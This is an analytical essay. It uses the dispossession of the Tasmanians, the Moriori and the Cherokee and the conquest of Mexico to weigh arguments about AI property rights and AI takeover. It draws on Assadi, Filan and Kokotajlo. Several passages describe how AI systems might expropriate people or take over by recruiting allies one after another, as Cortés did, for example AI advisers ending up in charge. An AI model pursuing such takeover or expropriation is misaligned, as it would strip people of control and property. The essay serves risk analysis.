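While the army hunted the bands, George Augustus Robinson, who ran a mission on Bruny Island, tried to talk to them. He travelled with a small party of Tasmanians, and between 1830 and 1842 they persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The government moved these people to a series of small islands, and then to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island, off the north-east coast.

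Wybalenna had rations and doctors, and there was no war, but people kept dying. Between 1832 and 1841, the settlement recorded 161 deaths and only seven births of children who lived to their first birthday. An outbreak of respiratory disease in 1833 killed 40% of the people exposed to it. After influenza arrived in 1837, the population fell by more than a third in a year. The 54 women of childbearing age had about a quarter of the births needed to keep a population steady. Repeated epidemics among people with very few children explain most of the decline, although the exact diagnoses are uncertain and Assadi writes that nobody fully understands why the survivors died out.

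### Two common errors

Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians reject the belief, held by most people for much of the twentieth century, that the Tasmanians died out completely. Estimates of their number in 2016 ranged from about 6,000 to over 23,000, depending on who did the counting. At least 25 Tasmanian women were living with sealers on other islands in 1831 and never went to Wybalenna. Several of them had children, and other people of Tasmanian descent lived in settler households. On AXRP, Assadi mentioned the sealers' descendants but still called the Tasmanians "basically extinct". No Tasmanian community kept its land and independence, but the Tasmanians have living descendants.

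The second error is to treat it as settled that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire. Assadi repeats the claim but rightly says it is disputed. Few people recorded Tasmanian life before the war destroyed it, so it proves little that an observer never saw anyone light a fire. The Tasmanians skilfully managed whole landscapes with fire, but they could have done so by carrying burning sticks from place to place, so the question remains open. Even so, Assadi's comparison with a human group of half a million years ago looks much too strong.

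### Did it pay, and could anyone have made a deal?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything from a people clearly served the takers' interests. He thinks it happened because the gap in capability was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a property system. He therefore guesses that AI systems are most likely to expropriate people if a sharply separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society.

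The colony certainly gained a lot of pasture, but it is less clear that it gained more by war than it would have by a settlement. The eastern bands numbered perhaps 1,000 people, and a wool colony could have fed them at little cost. The government ended up feeding the survivors anyway. But the landowners who earned money from the wool were mostly in much less danger from the fighting than the shepherds and stock-keepers in remote huts, many of whom were convicts. A war can benefit some people even if their side as a whole would have done better with a settlement.

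Assadi also writes that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Nobody could sign for the whole island, but the bands had leaders. TheCollector's *What Were the Aboriginal Nations of Pre-Contact Tasmania, Australia?* names one of them, Montpelliatta of the Big River nation, who organised raids before and during the war. Many Tasmanians spoke English by the 1820s, and stockmen had long traded bread and sugar to Tasmanian women for sex. The British negotiated a surrender band by band through Robinson, so they could presumably have tried to negotiate over land in the same way.

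It might not have worked, partly because the British authorities had little control over their own people. Settlers grazed sheep on land they had not yet been granted, and colonists abducted women and children. A band that made peace with the governor would still have had to fear stockmen, much as the Cherokee had to fear settlers who ignored Cherokee treaties.

The point about property holds up better, though the Tasmanians were not entirely outside British law. The colony executed a Tasmanian prisoner in 1826, but its law did not recognise the Tasmanians as owners of their hunting grounds. Sealers arrived in the late 1790s, and the worst fighting began more than twenty years later, after contact that included some trade. Assadi counts on decades of shared work to bring AI systems and people under one property system, but the Tasmanians gained no title to anything in about two decades of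 contact.

### The Moriori

The Chatham Islands are a harder case for Assadi, because the invaders and their victims were much more alike. *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (Boast, 2010) describes the islanders, the Moriori, as descendants of the same Polynesian settlers as the Māori. After about 1400, worsening seas cut the islands off, and the Moriori developed their own culture. They had little difference in rank and followed a law against killing, which they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku.

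Their first meeting with Europeans, in 1791, shows how seriously they took it. A misunderstanding with a British ship's crew ended with the sailors shooting a Moriori man who was defending his fishing nets. According to *The British*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the elders decided their own people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors.

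In November and December 1835, a British ship carried about 900 people of two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the Chatham Islands in two voyages. The Māori had heard that the land was good and that the Moriori would offer little resistance. The ship was overcrowded and they arrived in poor health, so the Moriori fed them and nursed them until they recovered. The newcomers then began to claim the land by walking across it, as was their custom.

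The Moriori called a council. Te Ara reports that 1,000 men attended, which seems high for a population of under 2,000. The younger men wanted to fight and argued that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders by two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the council agreed to keep it. By one well-known account, the council also resolved to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders attacked people returning to their villages, apparently before anyone could make the offer.

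The Māori invaders killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, Moriori were later proud that they had not killed a single Māori. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths among their people between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. Many died of European diseases, and their captors killed others. Some died of what Moriori called *kongenge*, a deep despair. Unlike Thompson's patient slave-owner, who keeps his slaves healthy, these owners lost most of theirs within a generation. Better care might not have stopped the epidemics, however.

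### A court that rewarded conquest

Britain annexed the Chatham Islands in 1842, which put the Moriori and their captors under one government. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* acknowledges that the Crown knew about the slavery in 1842 and did nothing to relieve it before the late 1850s. In 1862 Moriori elders led by Hirawanu Tapu petitioned the governor for their freedom and land. Solomon (2019), in *Moriori*, writes that missionaries had convinced them the government would listen. A magistrate proclaimed their release in 1863.

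The Native Land Court heard the competing claims to the land in 1870. By then fewer than 100 Moriori and about 20 Māori lived on the islands. Most of the invaders had gone home to Taranaki, on New Zealand's North Island, but some came back to argue their case. The Moriori relied on their long occupation and their obedience to the law of peace. The court gave more weight to conquest before 1840 followed by continued occupation, although Moriori custom did not recognise conquest as a source of title. After eight days it awarded more than 97% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga and the rest to the Moriori. Neither side had a lawyer, and Boast suspects that the Moriori would have done much better with one.

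Many of the landless Moriori had to leave, and by 1901 only 31 lived on the islands. They did not die out either, and a Moriori trust had over 900 adult members in 2020. The NZ Herald reports that the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori and Moriori claims against the Crown, called the 1870 awards "patently wrong" and thought the Moriori were entitled to at least half the land. The Tribunal's own *Te Manutukutuku* (2001) adds that the Crown could feasibly have intervened against slavery, and that many people died because it did not.

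### How large an advantage a conqueror needs

The Chatham Islands suggest, as Tasmania alone does not, that AI systems could endanger people before they are vastly more capable than people. The invaders there had guns, but they were outnumbered, had no industry or navy, and reached the islands on somebody else's ship. A moderate advantage in weapons was enough because the Moriori had decided not to resist. In the bargaining model, a side that inflicts no losses on its opponent has nothing to bargain with, and the invaders may have known before they sailed that the Moriori would not fight.

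But fighting back didn't save the Tasmanians. They inflicted far greater losses on the British than the Moriori did on the Māori, and their population collapsed at least as completely. These losses never outweighed the value of the pasture, and those who wanted the pasture suffered few of them. An AI company or an AI system that could restore its losses from backups would be even harder to deter this way.

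The Moriori were strongest relative to the invaders in the first days, when only about half of the invaders had landed and many were ill. The Moriori could perhaps have demanded terms then, or refused to let the second shipload land. Instead they nursed the sick, and once the invaders had recovered, nothing obliged them to treat the Moriori well in return.

When the taking began in Tasmania and the Chatham Islands, no enforced law recognised the weaker side as owners. This supports the property part of Assadi's reading more than the part about an enormous gap. It also makes the timing of the law important. In Tasmania, British law came with the settlers and gave them the land. In the Chatham Islands, it arrived seven years after the invasion, left people enslaved for another two decades, and then confirmed the conquerors' title because they had conquered early enough.

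## Native North America: two centuries of trade, then removal

The Tasmanians and the Moriori had no recognised title to the land they lost, but many Native peoples of North America had title under treaties that the United States had signed. For generations, these peoples had also sold Europeans goods that the buyers couldn't get without them, yet most lost nearly all their land.

### Hunters and farmers

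European hatters made their best felt from beaver fur, and Native hunters supplied much of it. In return, traders brought guns, kettles, knives, cloth, tobacco and alcohol. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670, bought furs at a few posts around the bay and employed only a few hundred men there in the eighteenth century. These men couldn't have replaced their suppliers. Hunters knew where the beavers were and carried the skins long distances by canoe, and women did the skilled work of preparing the skins. Hatters especially prized skins that people had worn as coats for a winter or more, because wear rubbed off the long outer hairs. The company therefore needed its suppliers alive and willing to trade with it, and they could choose to sell to the French or stay at home instead.

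Being needed doesn't always keep people free. From the 1740s, Russian traders in the Aleutian Islands took hostages from the villages and forced the men to hunt sea otters, and most of the islanders died within a few generations. The Russians could reach every village by ship, whereas a hunter who lived hundreds of miles inland from Hudson Bay could choose not to come and trade. This difference fits Thompson's model, in which people fare better if they can leave.

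The fur trade also didn't bring general peace. The French in Quebec bought furs from some nations and fought others. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, mention that a French governor in the late 1680s reported destroying more than a million bushels of corn at two Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) villages.

Farming settlers wanted the land itself. Their clearings and livestock drove away game, and they gained little from neighbours who hunted. The Hudson's Bay Company had good reason to keep farmers out, and for most of its history it did. When it allowed a farming colony at Red River in 1812, a quarrel over food supplies for the fur trade led within four years to a battle in which men allied with a rival fur company killed the governor and about twenty others. Further south, nobody kept farmers out, and the settler population of the United States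 rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870.

### Raid or trade

For a while the new republic bought land because it could not easily take it. It was short of money, had almost no army and feared an invasion from Canada. Carlos and colleagues write that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying was cheaper than seizing. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that an Indian war over settlements made by a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He preferred to send troops against the intruders.

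Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) turned this reasoning into a general model. Settlers who want a piece of land can fight for it or negotiate, and they choose whichever leaves them better off. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* lists what affects that choice. Better weapons make fighting more attractive, while clear land rights favor negotiation because the buyer knows whom to pay and other tribes will respect the sale. On this account, eastern farming peoples could sell land more easily than Plains peoples who followed the bison over large areas.

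According to Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the paper, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, and warfare became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the turning point slightly later. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties in the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

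The end of treaties is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from a dispute within Congress. The House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements that only the Senate could approve, and in 1871 Congress barred new treaties with a one-line addition to a spending bill. The government kept acquiring land by statute and presidential order, sometimes after negotiations.

The number of battles also depends on what one counts. Carlos and colleagues mention an older list of 160 major battles between the Revolution and 1890, and a study of military records that covers more than 1,800 violent incidents between 1830 and 1897.

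### Who pays for the fighting

Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army, which let settlers pass the cost of war to other people. In an invented example, 1,000 settlers want land worth $100,000, which they could buy for $60,000 or take in a war that costs $300,000. If they had to pay the full cost of either choice, they would buy. But if a million taxpayers share the cost of the war equally, the settlers' share is only $300, so they gain $99,700 by fighting, compared with $40,000 by buying. The country loses $200,000, but each taxpayer loses only 30 cents, which is hardly worth protesting.

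An army also employs people who benefit from wars. In *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, a review of a later book by Anderson, Birzer (2017) quotes the book's argument that officers and military officials advanced their careers and budgets by fighting. Anderson estimated that the Mexican War of 1846–48 raised the number of battles with Indians by almost 11 a year, and the Civil War by about 25 a year.

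These jumps may have had other causes. The Mexican War added a vast territory, and the 1860s brought a transcontinental railway and free homesteads. The army's size doesn't fit the theory neatly either. A US Army history on ibiblio describes how the army's strength declined for a decade after 1867, amid strong public feeling against a large standing army, while the wars on the Plains continued. Taxpayers usually paid for treaties too, so cost-shifting alone doesn't explain why settlers would prefer war. They would also have to expect it to bring them more land, or land sooner.

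A better test is a place where settlers had to do their own fighting. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) studies one such place, Acadia, the French settlements around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada. France and Britain passed the region back and forth, and neither gave the settlers much military help. A musket cost between a tenth and a third of a year's income per person in nearby Quebec. Both the Acadians and their Mi'kmaq neighbours made decisions by consensus, so a few land-hungry families could not easily draw everyone else into a war. The two peoples lived side by side for more than a century with almost no violence. *When Acadians and Mik'maq coexisted in a state of peaceful anarchy* (Cosh) describes how the Mi'kmaq traded furs for food and European goods, and how the two peoples began to intermarry.

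Quebec had the same sort of French settlers but a more active state. When it had 3,215 inhabitants, the king sent 1,200 soldiers, and the whole French empire paid for their campaign against the Mohawks.

The comparison supports Anderson and McChesney, though Acadia was also unusual because its farmers mostly drained salt marshes with dykes, and so took little land that the Mi'kmaq were using. Peace with the Mi'kmaq did not protect the Acadians from outsiders, and in 1755 British forces began deporting most of them.

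Candela and Geloso note in a footnote that conflicts with Native peoples were fewer and milder in Canada than in the United States, even though Britain paid for most of Canada's defence until 1867, which should have made colonists there reckless. The conflicts grew worse only after Canada began to govern itself. Britain paid for defence, but it also managed policy towards Native peoples and wanted them as allies. The important factor seems to be whether the people who decide on a war also bear its costs.

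### Treaties under pressure

The raid-or-trade model sorts dealings over land into peaceful purchases and fights. Several later writers object that many purchases were a mix of the two. In the model in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020), settlers first choose how much violence to use, which can include threats, driving off game animals and spreading disease. The Native nation then decides how hard to resist. Next, the settlers offer a price for the land, and if the nation refuses, the two sides fight a war that either may win.

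Suppose a nation's land is worth 100 to it, and a war would cost it 10 and give it a 50% chance of keeping the land. It can expect 40 from fighting (50% of 100, minus 10), so it should refuse any offer below 40. Then settlers drive off the game and burn the crops. The land is now worth only 60 to the nation, and hunger has cut its chance of winning to 30%. It can now expect only 8 from fighting (30% of 60, minus 10), so it will accept a price of 8, and a historian who counts battles and treaties will record only a treaty.

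Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo conclude that settlers use violence to lower the price of land even when both sides avoid war. They also find that outside help that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the payment. Wood tested the first idea on actual treaties in a master's thesis, *The elasticity of force* (1992), and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for Indian land.

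The law also lowered prices by leaving tribes with one possible buyer. From 1790, only the federal government could validly buy their land. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that Native nations could lawfully live on and use their land, but not sell it to whomever they pleased. People who hope to live on rents and sales among AI systems would need more than a formal title, because an owner who may deal with only one buyer has to take whatever that buyer offers.

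Carlos and colleagues tracked when land in 1,855 present-day counties first passed from a Native nation to the United States. In about half of them, this had happened by the end of the 1820s, before the period of frequent battles. Even a thin settler population in a neighbouring county made a transfer more likely. The Native owners don't seem to have got better terms, although more buyers nearby should have made their land more valuable and made them richer. Carlos and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of treaty language, which found that agreements became steadily harsher over the century.

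### The Cherokee

The Cherokee lived in the southern Appalachians, mainly in what are now Georgia, Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina, and sold deerskins to British traders for most of the eighteenth century. In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not given up and promised them farming tools. The Cherokee took up ploughing, raising livestock and spinning. The richest owned plantations and Black slaves, like their white neighbours. Research on an 1835 census shows that the Cherokee produced more than they needed to live on.

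The Cherokee arguably did as much as any people could to fit in with a powerful neighbour. In 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on that of the United States, with a legislature, an executive and courts. The Nation owned the land in common, while individuals owned the houses and fields they had made. By 1828 the Nation had a newspaper, printed partly in a script that Sequoyah, a Cherokee, had invented.

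Georgia saw the constitution as a threat, because a permanent Cherokee state would never give up its land. In 1802 the federal government had promised Georgia that it would buy the Indian land there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. That promise now conflicted with the guarantee to the Cherokee, who had refused to sell any more land since 1819. Georgia passed laws extending its authority over Cherokee territory and barring Cherokee from testifying against white people in court. In 1829 a gold rush began on Cherokee land.

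Andrew Jackson, who had become president that year, supported Georgia. About fifteen years earlier, Cherokee warriors had helped him win his most important victory over the Creeks, at Horseshoe Bend. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. The Act let the president offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their homelands and provided money for the move, but it did not authorise him to force anyone to go.

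The Cherokee went to court, but in 1831 the Supreme Court decided that it could not hear their case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign one. The next year it heard the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did nothing to enforce it. Worcester stayed in prison until the governor pardoned him in 1833. By then Georgia had held a lottery that gave white citizens land the Cherokee had never sold.

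At the end of 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the tribe's remaining eastern land, about 7 million acres, for $5 million and land in the West. They had no authority to do so. Thousands of Cherokee signed a protest, but the Senate approved the treaty by one vote. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee from their homes into camps, where disease spread. The Cherokee travelled 800 miles or more to what is now Oklahoma, most of them that winter.

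Nobody kept a full count of the dead. Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who made the journey, guessed that 2,000 died in the camps and another 2,000 on the way. Later estimates of the total start at about 2,000, and the demographer Russell Thornton suggested that 8,000 would not be unreasonable. The eastern Cherokee had numbered about 16,500 in 1835, so between about an eighth and nearly half of them died.

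In a list of treaties and battles, the Cherokee removal counts as a treaty. It is also evidence against the idea that clear land rights lead to fair negotiation, because few Native nations had clearer rights than the Cherokee.

Some Native people avoided removal. Carlos and colleagues report that in Michigan only 651 of about 8,000 Native people moved west. Many of those who stayed lived on reservations. Others had saved the annual payments they received for earlier land sales and bought land at public auctions, which gave them the same kind of title as any white farmer. That must have helped, but Carlos and colleagues think the main reason so few left was that fewer settlers wanted land in Michigan than in Georgia.

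### Did removal pay?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from the American point of view. Jefferson, as president, had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need much less land and could part with the rest. Assadi thinks this worked well with the Cherokee until Jackson broke the agreements, both out of racism and because the government couldn't stop white intruders. Tribes further west then had less reason to trust American offers, which made the later wars worse. If removal was such a mistake, it is poor evidence that AI systems acting in their own interest would dispossess people.

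Filan questioned this on AXRP. He said property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. He imagined many AI systems, each with perhaps a 0.5% chance of taking something from people. If 200 of them act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%, and once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but answered that AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed the intruders on Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States would have had difficulty policing its own president.

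The best evidence for Assadi comes from Florida, where the Seminoles refused to leave. According to *NAMED CAMPAIGNS*, a list of the US Army's Indian wars, the fighting lasted from December 1835 to August 1842. Estimates of the cost usually range from $30 million to $40 million, at least 60 times the half million dollars Congress had set aside in the Removal Act. About 1,500 soldiers died, most of them from disease. The army also captured the Seminole leader Osceola under a flag of truce, which probably made others less willing to negotiate.

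The sums at stake in the Cherokee case were smaller. The 7 million acres were worth $8.75 million at the government's minimum price of $1.25 an acre, though good cotton land and gold mines were worth far more. Assadi suggests that tribes with modern farms might have needed only a tenth of their land. If the Cherokee had kept a tenth and sold the rest, the United States would have given up only 700,000 acres, worth under $900,000 at the minimum price, so removal looks foolish on those terms.

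But the Cherokee had stopped selling. Farming gave them new reasons to keep their land, and a written constitution made it easier to refuse together. The realistic alternative to removal may have been to go without most of the 7 million acres or pay much more for them. That makes removal look less foolish, at least to someone who didn't care what happened to the Cherokee.

It is also difficult to show that lost trust lengthened the later wars. Native nations in the West continued to make agreements with the United States. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. They may have had no better choice, or known little about the Cherokee. The two jumps in Anderson's estimate came with the Mexican War and the Civil War, years after removal, although he wasn't testing for an effect of removal.

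Even if removal did lengthen the wars, the country's losses were small compared with what it gained. In 1894 the US Census Office counted more than 40 Indian wars since the country's founding and estimated that about 19,000 white people and 30,000 Indians had died in them. That is fewer than 200 white deaths a year while the country expanded across the continent. Expansion was profitable even if broken promises caused all of those deaths.

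The history of the California treaties also supports Filan. The Senate rejected them and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. A California senator explained that some of the promised reservations contained minerals and that the whole army couldn't keep miners out. Elsewhere the government renegotiated its treaties, as many as four times for land in the same county. Congress didn't set up a general commission to hear the tribes' claims until 1946, and the commission paid them in money, not land.

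Filan also objected that taking part of a group's property can be worthwhile even if taking all of it isn't. Assadi agreed, and described Jefferson's plan as a "semi-coerced sale" that was economically rational, though not just. This is a large concession, because under that plan people could lose most of what they own without any breakdown of the property system. Assadi's estimate of a 5–10% risk from AI if the law gives AIs property rights answered a question about outcomes such as extinction or slavery, so it doesn't cover a future in which people keep only a tenth of their land.

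Both men also spoke of the United States as if it had a single set of interests. Taxpayers in New England paid for the war in Florida and got little from it, while a Georgian who won a farm in the lottery paid almost nothing and gained a great deal from removal.

### What had changed by 1830

For much of the eighteenth century the Cherokee were valuable to their neighbours as hunters and as allies against rival powers. By 1830 the deerskin trade had dwindled, and after 1815 the British no longer offered Native nations serious support against the United States. White Georgians bought little that only the Cherokee could supply, and planters used slaves for labour. The cotton gin, introduced in the 1790s to separate the fibre from the seeds, had made upland fields in the South far more profitable. The Cherokee had become better farmers, but this gave white Georgians no new reason to want them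 there.

Only the law remained, and the government had never enforced it firmly. An act of 1807 let the army remove squatters, but presidents seldom used it. Settlers gained votes as their numbers grew, while the Cherokee had none. In 1830, the year of the Removal Act, Congress gave squatters on public land the right to buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price, so people could now profit from having settled there illegally. The treaties also had a commitment problem, because the United States had made its promises when war was difficult and had to keep them after war became easy.

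The same change reached the Hudson's Bay Company's territory forty years later. In 1870 Canada took over the company's claim to a vast part of the continent, in exchange for £300,000 and the right to a twentieth of the fertile land. Native nations had never sold the company this territory. Canada then made treaties with the nations of the prairies to open the land to farmers, and when the bison disappeared, its officials withheld food from bands that would not move to reserves.

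## Mexico and Poland: does rivalry among many powers protect the weaker ones?

The Cherokee could bargain while Britain and the United States competed for Native allies, and they lost much of that advantage after 1815. Weak groups may therefore be safer among several rival powers than beside a single one, and if so, people might be safer with many AI systems than with one. But rivals can also recruit an outsider against each other, as happened in Mexico, where dozens of states were competing in 1519 and Spain ruled most of them within a few years. Rivals can also keep the peace by dividing up a weaker neighbour. The three great powers around eighteenth-century Poland distrusted one another, yet they divided all of it among themselves without fighting each other over it.

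### A region of rivals

Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. Gardiner's student paper *The Aztec Empire*, which relies mainly on a sixteenth-century history by Native writers, gives estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 people for the city and 1 million to 2.6 million for the surrounding valley.

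The Aztec empire was loosely organised. Most people belonged to a city-state with its own ruler, and Tenochtitlan led an alliance with two others, Texcoco and Tlacopan. The allies left the rulers of conquered cities in place, collected tribute and sent armies to destroy cities that rebelled. This took few resources, but subjects had little reason to be loyal except trade and fear. Tlaxcala, about 100 kilometres east of Tenochtitlan, had stayed independent. Its battles with the empire in 1503, 1506 and 1517 reportedly killed thousands.

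Such an empire can look secure for decades and then collapse within months. Suppose the capital rules ten cities, can defeat any revolt by fewer than seven of them, and destroys cities that rebel and fail. All ten would like to stop paying tribute, but none will rebel unless it expects six others to join. If an independent enemy as strong as three cities offers to help, only four have to rebel together. If a foreign army as strong as one city joins too, three are enough. The foreigners supply only a seventh of the strength the revolt needs, but when everyone sees them win a battle, each city has more reason to expect the others to rebel.

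### Why Tlaxcala joined Cortés

Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards before it joined them, though some historians think the soldiers in the first big battle were Otomí, a people on its border. The fighting lasted about two weeks, by one Spaniard's account. The Spaniards had taken serious losses and Tlaxcala still had large reserves, so it could probably have destroyed them. But its lords decided that people who fought this well would be useful against Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala used the alliance for its own ends at least as much as Cortés did. In October 1519 the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans massacred many people in Cholula, a city that had recently quarrelled with Tlaxcala.

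The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the capital that November. In the spring of 1520 Cortés had to leave for the coast, because the governor of Cuba had sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred hundreds of worshippers at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway with heavy losses.

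Tlaxcala took in Cortés and his men. Envoys from Tenochtitlan proposed an alliance against the Spaniards, and some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept, but the lords refused. Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them a share of the spoils and permanent freedom from tribute.

Smallpox reached the capital that autumn. It had probably come with the force from Cuba, and it killed people on both sides, including Moctezuma's successor and Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had done the most for the alliance with Cortés.

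When the siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, Cortés had roughly 1,000 Spaniards. Estimates of his Native allies run from 50,000 to 200,000, so Spaniards made up at most about 2% of his army. Texcoco, the second city of the Aztec empire, had changed sides. According to an estimate that Gardiner cites, desertions cut the empire's reserves from at least 250,000 soldiers to about 43,000. Xochimilco and other cities on the lake first offered Tenochtitlan their help and then attacked it. Their canoes and 13 small Spanish-built ships cut off the city's food and drinking water. The city needed water from outside because the lake around it was salty. It surrendered in August, after eleven weeks.

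### Winning without being stronger than everyone else

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, the AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquest of Mexico to argue against the idea that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. He added two cases from the same period. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and then ruled through puppets. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured major ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did.

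Kokotajlo concluded that a small group can occasionally conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the region's resources, knows little about the region, and has only moderately better weapons and diplomacy. The conquerors didn't even have to be united. Cortés was disobeying his superiors, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves during the conquest. Kokotajlo therefore thought that AI systems could compete fiercely with each other and still take over the world.

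In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to win the next one. People join because they expect others to join, so a newcomer has to make them expect that others will follow him rather than the existing ruler. An AI could do the same through people. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, which ends with the advisers in charge.

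This is a problem for the argument from trade, which relies on a balance of power. Mexico had such a balance in 1519, but it protected neither Tenochtitlan nor Tlaxcala, because they never combined against the Spaniards. Together they could have destroyed them at almost any time before the siege. Barnett expects plots among AI systems to fail because each additional ally makes exposure more likely. But most of Cortés's allies joined him openly, one after another, once joining looked safer than staying out.

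It is less clear what gave the Spaniards their advantage. When Filan suggested that steel armour had made them nearly invulnerable, Kokotajlo replied that many had exchanged it for the local cloth armour, and that plenty had died in battle. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, and credits the difference to the Spaniards' experience from earlier conquests, such as the Canary Islands. This is a guess that nobody can test. The Spaniards may also have gained from being outsiders, because cities that would never have followed Tlaxcala, an old enemy, could follow a stranger who had no part in their quarrels.

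### Disease, hindsight and the choice of cases

Barnett thought Kokotajlo had badly underrated disease. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and so helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs. Africans were resistant to Old World diseases, and malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine to treat it.

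Kokotajlo answered that disease had nothing to do with Albuquerque's victories, and that Cortés had won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. He added that if an epidemic cuts an empire's strength by 90%, an invader who faced odds of 10,000 to 1 still faces odds of 1,000 to 1. For a while he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

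Barnett argued that a state which loses most of its people can no longer organise itself at all, and the calculation misses this because it counts only soldiers. His argument may well describe Peru. It fits Tenochtitlan less well, because a city that held out for eleven weeks against perhaps 100,000 attackers still had a working chain of command. Disease probably mattered more after the city fell, when Kokotajlo himself suggested it may have enabled the Spaniards to turn on their allies. Epidemics kept killing Native people for a century while ships brought more Spaniards, so allies who waited for a better moment to resist only grew weaker.

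Hindsight also distorts the story, because knowing that Spain ended up ruling Mexico makes it easy to read the whole war as Cortés's plan. Much of the evidence comes from his letters, and he had disobeyed orders and needed to impress his king. Gardiner sides with historians who give more credit to the Native allies, and argues that Spanish weapons and disease could not have defeated a united Mexico. If so, the war is weaker evidence for Spanish cunning. But it is no more comforting for people, because Tlaxcala's lords became subjects of Spain even though they may have been right in 1521 that they were using the Spaniards.

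Kokotajlo rejected the charge that he had picked convenient cases. He argued that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within thirty years can't be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Before he looked for a third case, he had also predicted that there would be one, and he then found Albuquerque. When someone asked him after his talk about failed expeditions, he knew of perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered around the Americas and starved.

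But looking for a third success is a weak test because it can't turn up failures. Spain had much more trouble with peoples who had no single ruler. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept most of their land until the nineteenth century. The fast conquests show that a small party can bring down an empire by leading its resentful subjects, but not how often small parties win.

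### What each group kept

Tlaxcala did better than any other Native state. In 1535 Charles V, king of Spain, granted it the title of city and a coat of arms after its leaders sent an embassy to his court. The Crown also mostly kept it out of the encomienda system, under which individual Spaniards received tribute and labour from particular Native towns. The Crown later sent Tlaxcalan families to settle the dangerous northern frontier and gave them further privileges in return.

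The Tlaxcalans had to keep defending these rights. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes them reminding the Crown of their services for centuries afterwards. Some of their nobles were still using their rank at the end of colonial rule. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* describes one, Don José Salazar, whose noble status helped him qualify as a master goldworker. The officials who admitted him made him swear never to take a non-Spanish apprentice.

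The Crown soon broke the promise of freedom from tribute when it began collecting maize from the province. Nobody in Mexico could have enforced that promise against Spain. Spain's allies now faced the problem that had once kept the Aztecs' subjects quiet, which was that no city could safely rebel unless it expected many others to join.

Nobles on the losing side whom the Spaniards found useful did surprisingly well. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel received the town of Tlacopan and its tribute, and her husband and children later went to court over her inheritance. Other descendants became Spanish nobles. But a study of the *Aztec aristocracy* concludes that the conquest practically eliminated the central government and the military and priestly ranks. Cortés had the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, tortured for gold, and had him hanged in 1525.

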